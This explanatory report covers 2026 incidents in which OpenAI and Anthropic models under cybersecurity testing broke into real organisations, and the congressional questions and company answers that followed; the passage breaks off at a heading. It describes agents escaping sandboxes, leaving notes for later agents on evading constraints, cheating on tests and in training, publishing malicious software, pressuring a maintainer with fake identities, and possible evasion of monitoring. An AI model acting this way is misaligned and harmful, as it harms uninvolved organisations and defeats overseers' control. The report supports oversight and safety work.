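# How OpenAI and Anthropic answered House Democrats about escaped AI agents in 2026

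## The July 2026 incidents and what members of Congress can demand

In July 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed that AI models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests that measure how well a model can hack, and neither company had meant its models to attack anyone real. On August 10, a group of House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent questions to the two chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, with answers due by August 24. Casar also wanted both men to testify before Congress.

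An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes many actions in a row, such as running code or visiting websites, with little human supervision. A test environment, or sandbox, is a computer system that should have no connection to the internet or to anything else while a model works inside it. An evaluation run is one attempt by a model at a test task. The logs are the stored record of what the models did, wrote and sent, including the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working out what to do. Most of what anyone can establish about these incidents comes from the logs. In their letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, the lawmakers complained that neither company had yet published the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

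### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers to download. On July 16 the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that earlier that week it had caught an intruder in its production systems, the computers that run its live service. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and digital keys that the company's services use. Hugging Face had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but it was still checking whether the intruder had touched partner or customer data.

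The case stood out because Hugging Face concluded, from a log of more than 17,000 events, that an autonomous agent system had run the whole campaign over a weekend. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know which AI model powered the agents. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines.

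On July 21, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* that the agents were its own. The company had been testing a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, on ExploitGym, a standard set of hacking tasks. To measure the most the models could do, it had reduced their tendency to refuse such work and switched off the filters that block dangerous activity in its public products. According to OpenAI, the models set out to cheat on the test. The test environment had one narrow opening, an internal server through which they could install software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to move through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, which they had inferred held the answers,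 and took solutions from its production database.

In a further update on July 28, OpenAI described the unreleased model as a research prototype that it had never planned to release and had since deactivated. It also disclosed that the models had entered four accounts on four other online services during the Hugging Face incident, and "a few" more in other evaluations. OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face had by then published a long reconstruction of the attack, and the Fortune reporter Forlini (2026) contrasted the two companies' disclosures in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The next day OpenAI promised a technical report within weeks and confirmed that two outside groups would examine the models' behaviour: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

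The most damaging details came from OpenAI staff at a security conference in Las Vegas on August 5. According to *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026), a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the agents exchanged notes on a hidden message board throughout May and June and eventually found a way onto the internet. Staff noticed and cleaned up the compromised system. Two days later the agents escaped again, and nobody noticed. So the Hugging Face incident followed a second escape, which OpenAI's July posts had not mentioned.

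It was also unclear who discovered the break-in. OpenAI had written on July 21 that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". At the conference, Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, said staff had not realised the models had escaped a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Both statements can be true only if the team found traces of the activity after the fact. In any case, the discovery came a week late according to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, as Fortune noted in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

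### The three Claude incidents

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and by July 24 had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. The search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic made the break-ins public on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

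All six took place in a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that builds such tests for AI companies and helps run them. The task in each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. In fact, the machines had a live connection because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither firm knew it. Anthropic's instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look. Irregular's spokesperson told the Post that the firm had resolved the issues and was drafting standards for safer testing.

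The three incidents involved three different models, with different results:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. Over four runs it took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considered the most serious impact. In all four runs the model's reasoning reached the conclusion that the system was real, and in all four the attack went on.
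- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped piece of software in a public registry. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model collected and then used to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model, which Anthropic did not plan to release, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once its reasoning arrived at the conclusion that the machine had no connection with the exercise.

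The Mythos 5 case shows that a model's stated beliefs about its surroundings can be very unreliable. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning trace that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then reasoned that the internet must be simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the newest model was the one that stopped, but it conceded that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. This seems right, because each model faced a different scenario and a different victim. With only one incident per model, it is impossible to tell whether the newest model had better judgement or an easier situation.

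The disclosure does establish that no one was watching closely. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic itself took up to three months to notice, and it acknowledged that live monitoring of the logs would have revealed the problem sooner. The lawmakers focused on this delay in their letter to Amodei, also released by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). The July search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic (2026) added in September in a longer assessment of its models' conduct.

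On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (*Incident Report*, 2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and found no resulting harm, though in the worst case an agent created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

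### Whether the models escaped

Journalists that fortnight described AI models as "escaping" and going "rogue". "Escape" fairly describes what happened at OpenAI, where the models got past restrictions on their network access by exploiting a flaw that even the software's maker didn't know about. The word fits the Claude models less well because their network connection was open from the start, and Anthropic could truthfully write that none of them had deliberately tried to leave the test environment.

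OpenAI also had an incident of the second kind. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models, also in a test by Irregular with an accidental internet connection, had broken into a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. Meta, the owner of Facebook, described a similar case and also traced it to Irregular.

Because the connection was open, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the term for whether a model's conduct matches what its developers intend. This convincingly explains how Claude reached the internet, but it explains much less about what happened afterwards. The open connection does not explain why Opus 4.7 carried on through four runs after identifying the target as real in its own reasoning.

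Other critics objected to the word "rogue" because it flatters the companies. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argued in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that switching off safeguards is a human decision, and that the models followed the instructions they had. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued more bluntly in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that getting around network restrictions and into servers is exactly what systems built for ExploitGym are for, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. Both are right that the events can be explained without a model having secret ambitions. But Newport gives too little weight to the fact that the agents got past a limit OpenAI had set and expected to hold, and reached Hugging Face, which was not part of the exercise. And if the fault does lie mainly in how people set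 up and watched these tests, only those people can explain it, so it matters who can question them.

### Who can compel an answer

In August 2026, Casar and the other signatories belonged to the minority party in the House. Republicans held the majority and therefore chaired the committees, which have most of the power to investigate. There were four ways to get information from a company, and the signatories could use only the weaker ones on their own.

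Any member of Congress can send a letter requesting information, set a deadline and publish the letter. *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), a report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, says individual members may seek the voluntary cooperation of private persons but may not open an official committee investigation, call an official hearing or issue a subpoena. The same rules apply to a committee's ranking member, its senior member from the minority party. The August 24 deadline therefore had no legal force. OpenAI and Anthropic could answer all, some or none of the questions, though silence would bring bad publicity and the resentment of people who might one day hold the majority.

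That pressure is often enough. Simply asking often works, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), which deals mainly with government agencies but has lessons that extend to private companies. Unlike those agencies, however, an AI company doesn't depend on Congress for its budget, and its lawyers have reason to be careful about what it puts in writing while others are considering legal action. Days before the August 10 letters, 15 Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records of the incidents.

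A briefing is a voluntary meeting too, usually private, at which company staff explain something to members of Congress or their aides. Staff can go into more technical detail than in a letter and may speak more freely, but the public normally learns only what the participants choose to repeat. For lawmakers who had asked for logs to be published, a briefing could supplement a written answer but hardly replace it.

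A hearing is a formal committee session, normally public, at which witnesses make statements and take questions. Altman and Amodei each testified at one in 2023, when they assured a Senate Judiciary subcommittee of their companies' commitment to safety. At a House hearing, every committee member may question each witness for up to five minutes, so if a witness avoids a question, the next member can ask it again. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes a House rule that lets minority members call their own witnesses for at least one day of a hearing if a majority of them ask the chair before the hearing ends. But the minority cannot start a hearing, so it can use this right only when one is already under way.

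A subpoena is a legal order to testify, hand over documents, or both. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) found that most House committees let the chair issue one. Many require the chair to consult or notify the ranking member first. On the Committee on Energy and Commerce, for example, the chair must give notice and, where practicable, consult 72 hours ahead. These requirements don't let the ranking member block a subpoena or issue one. Committees can also authorise a subpoena by majority vote, but in 2026 Democrats would have needed Republican votes to do so.

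If a witness defies a subpoena, only the full House can authorise enforcement, either by seeking criminal prosecution for contempt of Congress or by asking a federal court to declare that the witness must comply. The committee that issued it must be acting within its jurisdiction and for a valid legislative purpose, and the recipient keeps constitutional protections such as the right against self-incrimination.

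The difference between a letter and a subpoena mattered especially for the logs. Anthropic had promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript, and withheld the others to protect the organisations that its models had attacked. A letter cannot compel a company that gives such a reason to release more. A committee chair can negotiate redactions with the option of a subpoena, or issue what congressional lawyers call a "friendly subpoena", which gives a willing company legal cover to hand over material it would otherwise feel bound to withhold. Casar could do neither. In the August 10 letters, he and his colleagues called for oversight hearings and a full congressional investigation, which only the Republican majority and its committee chairs could start.

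## What the August 10 letters asked

Casar led both letters with Doris Matsui, a California Democrat. The letter to Altman has 23 numbered questions and 29 signatures, and the one to Amodei has 17 questions and 22 signatures, according to the copies Casar's office published. Many of the questions have several parts, and the first one to OpenAI has eight. The lawmakers asked both companies to publish the incident logs and to answer by August 24.

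Twenty-nine House Democrats signed the letter to OpenAI, and 22 of them also signed the one to Anthropic. The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* correctly counted "51 signatures between them", a total that includes those 22 people twice. Rozen (2026), in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, a Reuters report from the same day, also counted 29 lawmakers on one letter and 22 on the other.

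The signatories wrote as individual members of the minority, not on behalf of Congress or any committee, including the House oversight committee, on which Casar sat. The House Homeland Security Committee had asked Altman for a briefing on August 3, the only formal request backed by a committee, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. Casar asked Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings in a third letter, which the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) released the same day.

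The questions to the two companies overlap heavily, often word for word:

| Subject | Questions to OpenAI | Questions to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and detection | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 3 |
| Monitoring | 8, 9, 10 | 5, 6, 8 |
| Warnings and earlier incidents | 4, 6, 13, 17, 18 | 4, 10, 13 |
| The models' reasoning and incentives | 12, 15 | 9, 15, 16 |
| Internal deployment and model versions | 3, 14 | 2, 11 |
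| Software flaws and reporting to government | 16, 21 | 12, 14 |
| Safeguards and commitments | 7, 11, 19, 20, 22 | 7 |
| What the company still did not know | 23 | 17 |

### Timeline and detection

OpenAI had published very few dates. Fortune (2026) reported that its president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident at a July 23 press event by pointing to the continuing investigation. Two days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) gave approximate dates from anonymous sources and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face: the agent tried to break out around July 9, the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13, and the two companies first spoke about it around July 20. An OpenAI spokeswoman complained of "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

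The lawmakers asked for the date of every step, from the start of the test to OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face. They also asked whether OpenAI had identified the breach before or after Hugging Face did. Reuters' sources said OpenAI discovered it after Hugging Face's July 16 announcement, when staff found clues in the logs the following weekend. A full answer would have given times from the logs and corrected any dates that Reuters had got wrong.

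They also asked OpenAI to name each model and describe what it did, because press reports had left it unclear whether there were two models or two versions of one. They asked when OpenAI could have stopped the attack. To answer that properly, the company would have had to identify the first warning sign its staff could have acted on and explain why nobody did.

Anthropic had already answered part of the timeline question in its July 30 post, where it gave the dates of its search and wrote that it had notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. It had also made clear that it began the search because of OpenAI's disclosure, though the lawmakers still asked it to confirm this. It had not given the date and length of each of the six runs, or the time when Claude entered each organisation's systems. The lawmakers also asked what data the models had kept or exposed. For the database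 that Opus 4.7 reached, a full answer would have specified what the rows contained and whether Anthropic still held copies in its records.

### Monitoring

The lawmakers asked OpenAI whether and how it had monitored the agent during the Hugging Face incident. They cited reports that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default, and asked whether this was true and whether it had changed. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, had raised the same issue days earlier, telling Fortune (2026) that he did not understand why leading AI companies weren't analysing their agents' logs, which he called "101 of agent monitoring". A useful answer would have described which systems had monitoring, whether a person or a program checked the logs, and who received the alerts.

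One part of question 8 concerns a more serious allegation. One of the people who spoke to Reuters described cases in earlier tests "in which monitoring systems had been disconnected". Reuters could not establish any link to the Hugging Face incident and did not report who or what had disconnected the systems. If engineers had done it, the fault would lie in OpenAI's procedures, but if a model had done it, OpenAI would have had evidence before July of a model evading oversight. The Next Web wrote of "a model quietly defeating its safeguards", which goes further than the single source did. The lawmakers, more cautiously, asked whether any model had disabled or evaded monitoring, and separately asked OpenAI to describe every case of disconnection, including its date, cause and duration.

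In question 10, the House Democrats asked when OpenAI first learned that its models could get around sandboxes, and what it did in response. At the Las Vegas conference, OpenAI's engineers had already described an escape that happened before the Hugging Face incident, so the company must have learned of the problem before that incident. It was still unclear how much warning the company had and what it changed in that time.

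The monitoring questions to Anthropic were mostly about Irregular. The lawmakers asked whether Anthropic had verified the security of Irregular's test environment, why Irregular had failed to detect the incidents, and whether Anthropic had helped design or review Irregular's monitoring. Anthropic had conceded on July 30 that both firms could have checked the internet connections and reviewed the logs more thoroughly, and wrote that it was approaching the fixes as though it alone were responsible. But it attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" without explaining what each side had believed or who was supposed to check what. A full answer would have explained how the firms divided responsibility, what they checked before the tests, and what records Irregular kept of traffic to the internet.

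The lawmakers did not ask OpenAI any of these questions, although they mentioned in their letter to Altman that one of the company's models had also reached the internet during a test by Irregular. If they had asked, they could have compared the two companies' accounts of the same contractor.

### Warnings and earlier incidents

The lawmakers asked both companies whether anyone, inside or outside, had warned them of such an incident. They also asked why any measures OpenAI took in response to warnings had been insufficient. According to a Financial Times report that Newport cites, someone had warned OpenAI of a possible "breakaway hacking incident", and early tests had shown that the company lacked the right safeguards to stop models from planning ways around their restrictions. OpenAI staff were reportedly "unsurprised" by what happened. A full answer from OpenAI would have identified the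 warnings, when they arrived and how the company responded.

The broadest request in either letter was for a count of unauthorised actions over the past year. It covered any case in which a model left a sandbox, entered a system without permission, obtained credentials nobody had issued to it, interfered with monitoring or changed its own permissions. The companies had to specify whether each case happened in training, in evaluation or in ordinary internal work, and how many they had disclosed. Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs could not answer this because it covered only cybersecurity evaluations, so it would have missed, for example, a coding assistant that exceeded its permissions inside the company.

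The lawmakers also asked whether each company believed it had found every unauthorised action by the models involved, and on what basis. A "yes" would have meant little without the number of runs searched, the search method, and an estimate of how many cases that method misses. The question was a good one because Anthropic's July search had missed the January incident.

The lawmakers also asked OpenAI which services hosted the "few" accounts that its models had entered in other evaluations, and whether it would publish the details. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not named the four services its agents had entered during the Hugging Face incident. The lawmakers did not ask for those names, however, so OpenAI could have answered their question completely without disclosing them.

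### The models' reasoning and incentives

The lawmakers wanted to know why the models had attacked real companies. They asked for the task prompt, the scoring rules and the reasoning traces from each test. The scoring rules matter because a test that rewards a correct answer, however the model obtains it, also rewards stealing it. The traces might show whether a model had planned to hide its actions, avoid being shut down or gain more access than the task required, any of which would be more worrying than cheating on a test.

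The lawmakers demanded that the companies publish the logs, but their questions about reasoning also let the companies "characterize in detail" what the traces contained. This weakened the demand, because a company could summarise the evidence against itself and outsiders could not check the summary. The lawmakers also did not specify what redactions they would accept, although Anthropic had already given the privacy of its models' victims as a reason to withhold transcripts. On September 2, after the deadline, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) released a letter in which Casar again criticised OpenAI for not publishing the logs.

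#### Notes for later agents

In question 15 to OpenAI, the lawmakers asked about notes that a model might have left for later models. Three people had told Reuters that an agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints. OpenAI had since confirmed part of this at the Las Vegas conference, saying that its agents had found a way to leave messages for later agents, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026).

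It remained unclear whether OpenAI and Reuters' sources were describing the same notes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported OpenAI's account that the agents used their message board to exchange ideas on how to cheat in the tests. Instructions for escaping OpenAI's control would be different from ideas for cheating, though an agent that needs the internet to cheat could have written both. The lawmakers asked OpenAI to describe every instance, including what the model left, where it left it and how OpenAI responded. The best answer would have included the text of the notes.

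#### Claude's attempts to get money

Anthropic had disclosed that Mythos 5 tried to get money during the attack in which it published malicious software. The model needed an account at PyPI, the public registry for Python software, which required an email address, and to get an email address it needed a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number "through several different means", then found a free email provider that let it register.

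The lawmakers asked what those means were, since Anthropic hadn't said, and how close they came to working. Asking strangers for money is very different from trying to use a stolen payment card, but either could have affected people Anthropic had not mentioned. A full answer would have listed each attempt and anyone it involved. The obvious place to look for these details was the transcript Anthropic had promised to publish, since it came from an attack of this kind.

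#### Whether Claude believed it was in a simulation

Anthropic's view that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure depended on the claim that Claude attacked real organisations because it thought they were part of a simulation. In Question 16 to Anthropic, the most technically demanding in either letter, the lawmakers objected that the published evidence for this claim seemed to come only from the models' reasoning traces. They noted that Anthropic's own research had found that such traces often omit the factors that drive a model's behaviour.

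The House Democrats asked whether Anthropic had used any other method on these runs, such as activation probes or counterfactual re-runs. An activation probe is a simple statistical tool that reads a model's internal activity, in this case for signs that the model believed its surroundings were simulated. A counterfactual re-run repeats a task with one detail changed. For instance, Anthropic could have run the Mythos 5 test again in a sealed environment with a prompt stating that the internet connection was real. If the model published the malicious software just as often, its belief in a simulation could hardly be the main explanation. Anthropic had suggested in July that a different prompt might have changed Claude's behaviour, but it had not reported an experiment to test this.

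The lawmakers slightly overstated Anthropic's position by omitting its caveat that the distinction between the two kinds of failure is not perfectly sharp. Their objection is still sound, and they could have gone further about the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised its target as real. Anthropic wrote in one passage that in two of those runs the model had reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, but in another it gave this explanation for every run in which a model had recognised a real system and carried on. The lawmakers did not ask about this discrepancy, though the reasoning traces they requested would probably have resolved it.

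### Internal deployment and reporting to government

AI companies use their own models for coding, research and other work, sometimes long before the public can. The lawmakers asked both companies whether they were using the models involved in the incidents internally, and for what. They also asked which internal systems, if compromised by a model, could let it influence the training or testing of future models. A complete answer would have amounted to a list of each company's most sensitive systems, which would have been better suited to a private briefing than to publication.

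In both letters, the House Democrats asked whether the test versions had the same safety training as the public ones or were "helpful-only" versions, which companies train to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. Anthropic had already said on July 30 that its models kept their safety training but ran without the usual external filters and monitoring. OpenAI had disclosed only that it had made its models less likely to refuse, so it still had to explain how it had done so and what tools and credentials it had given them.

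The lawmakers asked whether each company had rules for informing its leadership, the victims, law enforcement and government agencies, and whether it had followed them. Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI contacted it, according to Reuters. A full answer would have named each agency OpenAI informed and the date. The lawmakers also asked how many previously unknown software flaws the models had discovered, and whether the companies had reported them to the software's maintainers and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American computer systems. This question was more urgent for OpenAI, whose models had found new flaws. Anthropic had reported that Claude used only basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

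### Safeguards and commitments

The lawmakers asked both companies to commit to safeguards that would "guarantee" no repeat, and asked whether they would keep pursuing AI that could improve itself before those safeguards were in place. No company could honestly give such a guarantee. The questions about specific changes were more useful, especially those about how Anthropic would catch incidents as they happened and what it had changed in its work with outside testers. Anthropic could have answered these by naming the new checks, their start dates and the people responsible. The lawmakers also asked Anthropic whether it would keep Congress informed.

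One request to Anthropic seems to be a drafting error. The lawmakers asked whether "this forthcoming model" would undergo new safety tests, but their letter to Anthropic mentions no such model. The same words appear in the letter to OpenAI, where they refer to a model that Altman was reportedly about to preview to the White House. In the OpenAI letter, the lawmakers also asked whether that model belonged to the same family as those involved in the Hugging Face incident. They asked what Altman had meant when he told a podcast that OpenAI had "paused training", whether the pause covered all models or just the prototype, and on what basis any training had resumed.

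Only OpenAI received questions about its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding which safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability. The lawmakers asked how OpenAI had classified the models involved, when and by whom, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test. In question 22, they also asked about a model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and had rated high-risk for cybersecurity. The framework called for safeguards against misalignment, but OpenAI left them out, saying that the model could not work autonomously for long periods. That same month, according to Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked robust tests for that ability.

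This is a strong criticism, because OpenAI had relied on the absence of an ability that it could not measure well. The Hugging Face incident involved later models, so it does not prove that the February model had the ability. But it made the exemption much harder to defend for those later models, and in a full answer OpenAI would have said whether it still applied the exemption.

Finally, the lawmakers asked both companies what they still did not know, including whether their current security could prevent another incident. To answer fully, each company would have had to identify any missing logs, systems it had not yet searched, and behaviour it could not explain.

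## Anthropic's answer of August 24

Anthropic answered the lawmakers on August 24, the day of their deadline and a week before OpenAI did. It did not release the logs. On September 2, Casar called the answer "insufficient" in a follow-up letter, which he signed alone, and gave Amodei until September 15 to answer in full. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), a press release from the same day, links to both documents.

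This section reconstructs the answer from the passages that Casar quoted or summarised in his follow-up letter, which his office published. He chose those passages as a critic and had little reason to quote anything that satisfied him.

### What Anthropic told the lawmakers

Some of the answer repeated the report of July 30. Anthropic dated the earliest incident to April and the start of its transcript review to July 23, so the first break-in had gone unnoticed for about three months. Casar pointed out that the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and he found nothing in the answer to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic later found the incident from January, so the April date was wrong.

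Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had recognised that publishing its booby-trapped package "would be a real-world attack if its environment were real", and had "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Casar described this as a model reasoning past its own correct conclusion. The passage he quoted doesn't quite support that, since a model can see what would follow if the internet were real without concluding that it is. But he could have quoted the July report, in which Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had "correctly intuited that it was accessing the open internet" before persuading itself otherwise.

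Anthropic also told the lawmakers that its production safeguards "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". These safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited hacking. Casar objected that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate the claim without the logs. He was right, but an outsider would also have to run the safeguards on the logs.

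Casar did not mention the assurance's bigger weakness, that it covers only products with the safeguards. Anthropic had run these tests without them. A week later, the company also acknowledged that the partners with access to Mythos 5 use it without cyber safeguards. The assurance therefore did not cover those partners or the next round of tests.

The newest part of the answer was a description of follow-up experiments, given in reply to question 16, on evidence beyond the reasoning traces. Anthropic described resampling and belief-testing experiments. In resampling, researchers restart a model partway through a recorded run, which is close to the counterfactual re-runs that the lawmakers had suggested. Casar complained that Anthropic had provided very little information about the results. The work was still going on a week later, but Anthropic could have told the lawmakers what it had tried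 so far and what the early results suggested.

### The August 31 post

Anthropic published much more on August 31, in a post addressed to the public. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers the three Claude incidents and the one at AISI. In its July report, Anthropic had considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. In the August post, it blamed a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems.

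Anthropic called the first problem motivated reasoning: when the models found evidence that the internet was real, they may have interpreted it in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The second was recklessness, a willingness to do harm on the real internet for the narrow goal of solving a test. Anthropic added that the tests had contributed, since it had told Claude there was no internet access when there was. It described these findings as preliminary, but they were a substantial retreat from its July position and bore out the doubts the lawmakers had expressed in question 16.

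#### Changes to testing

Anthropic conceded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. While it added more, it had paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. One new layer was a classifier that checks for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal sandboxes to stronger isolation and extended its existing practice of having its models look for ways out so that it could close them.

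Outside firms that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now had to follow a set of practices, or at least Anthropic had asked them all to commit to it:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the firm verifies this before every evaluation.
- The model under test first tries to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
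- The firm confirms that the task has a solution.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed, and phrases limits as instructions.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and ends the run if the model goes out of bounds.

Two of these practices directly address what went wrong. Opus 4.7 and the internal research model both turned to real companies after failing to reach their fictional targets, which is the danger of an exercise with no working solution. An instruction not to use the internet would still have applied with the connection open, whereas Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access was false. Anthropic did not explain how it would check that its partners complied, and it had already let outside evaluations resume.

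#### Changes to training

The post also covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Anthropic had paused the riskier tasks for its unreleased models for several weeks while it built a similar classifier for them. By August 31 most of this training was running again, though some high-risk tasks remained on hold. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that Anthropic had "paused training of unreleased models", and compared this to a two-week pause at OpenAI. Anthropic itself mentioned pausing only the higher-risk tasks.

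Anthropic suspected that faults in this training were partly to blame for the incidents. If a model can win a reward by cheating, or cannot win it any other way, it may learn to cheat elsewhere. In February the company threw away three days of training on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. By spring, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as broken, open to cheating or otherwise faulty.

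To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own tasks in which models had cheated or could have. It then tested the model in simulated scenarios, some based on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents. A second AI model generated the result of every action, so nothing real was at risk. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside companies and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the model before this training nor any public model Anthropic tested behaved as badly.

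The experiment is good evidence that cheating in training can produce this kind of conduct. It is much weaker evidence about the three Claude incidents, which involved models that had been through Anthropic's normal quality checks. Anthropic offered the link only as a hypothesis. The experiment also does not explain why Claude models attacked real companies if the public models behaved comparatively well in simulations.

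More important for the lawmakers' questions, Anthropic also admitted finding that it had accidentally trained on the models' reasoning traces in a fraction of its training runs. The company works hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. If any of the models involved had been trained this way, there would be even less reason to trust the traces behind Anthropic's July account.

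#### Security staff and the METR review

The post described a security effort that began in early April. Most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer, before anyone had noticed the break-ins. The trade publication ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* misread this as a current effort, reporting that Anthropic "is seconding 150 product engineers" to work on security. The effort reflects rather badly on Anthropic, because the company put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary, in the same month that the Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 break-ins may have begun. By Anthropic's own account, the effort missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

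Anthropic also wrote that it was "planning to work with METR for an independent review". It had been "in dialogue" with METR on July 30, when it proposed to give the nonprofit all the transcripts and let it run the models. The review was still only a plan on August 24, while OpenAI, as ITPro noted, had already published METR's review of the OpenAI incident.

### Casar's objections

In the follow-up letter, Casar accused Anthropic of failing to fully answer "a majority of the questions". His specific complaints correspond to nine of the 17 questions (4, 7, 9, 10 and 13 to 17) in the letter his office released on August 10. Nine is a bare majority, and it includes question 16, on which Anthropic had described experiments but given few of the results. He presented his list as examples, so he may have had others in mind. He made no specific complaint about the answers on the timeline, the models'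 safety training or the discovery of software flaws, all of which Anthropic had covered at least in part on July 30.

#### The logs

The lawmakers' first request in August, ahead of their numbered questions, was for Anthropic to publish the logs, and it had not done so. On July 30 it had said it was withholding them to protect the affected organisations, and had promised to work on releasing more transcripts when it could. Casar quoted no reason from the August 24 answer, and Anthropic did not address the subject in its August 31 post.

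Casar did not respond to the reason Anthropic gave in July. He could have asked for redacted transcripts or a release date. He could also have asked about the one transcript Anthropic had promised to release by about August 6, from the run in which Mythos 5 published its malicious package. Anthropic announced its release in the September assessment, so the company seems to have missed its deadline by weeks.

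#### Unauthorised actions over the past year

Casar said Anthropic did not address question 10 at all, and he considered this the most notable gap. The question asked how often Anthropic's internally deployed models had gone beyond their permissions in the past year, and how many of those cases the company had disclosed.

Casar was less accurate about the last part of the question. In August, the lawmakers asked which internal systems would let a compromised model influence the training or testing of future models. In September, he complained that Anthropic had not identified the systems that a compromised model "could reach", which could be a much longer list than the one the lawmakers had requested.

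The August 31 post does not contain a count either. Anthropic had searched its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandboxes. It did find "various sandboxing misconfigurations that models made use of", none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Some of these might have belonged in an answer to question 10, but Anthropic did not say how many there were, and its search did not cover a full year or the models' everyday work inside the company. Anthropic had only just extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most of that work, so it may not have been able to produce a reliable total, but it could have told the lawmakers that.

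#### The scope of the 141,006 runs

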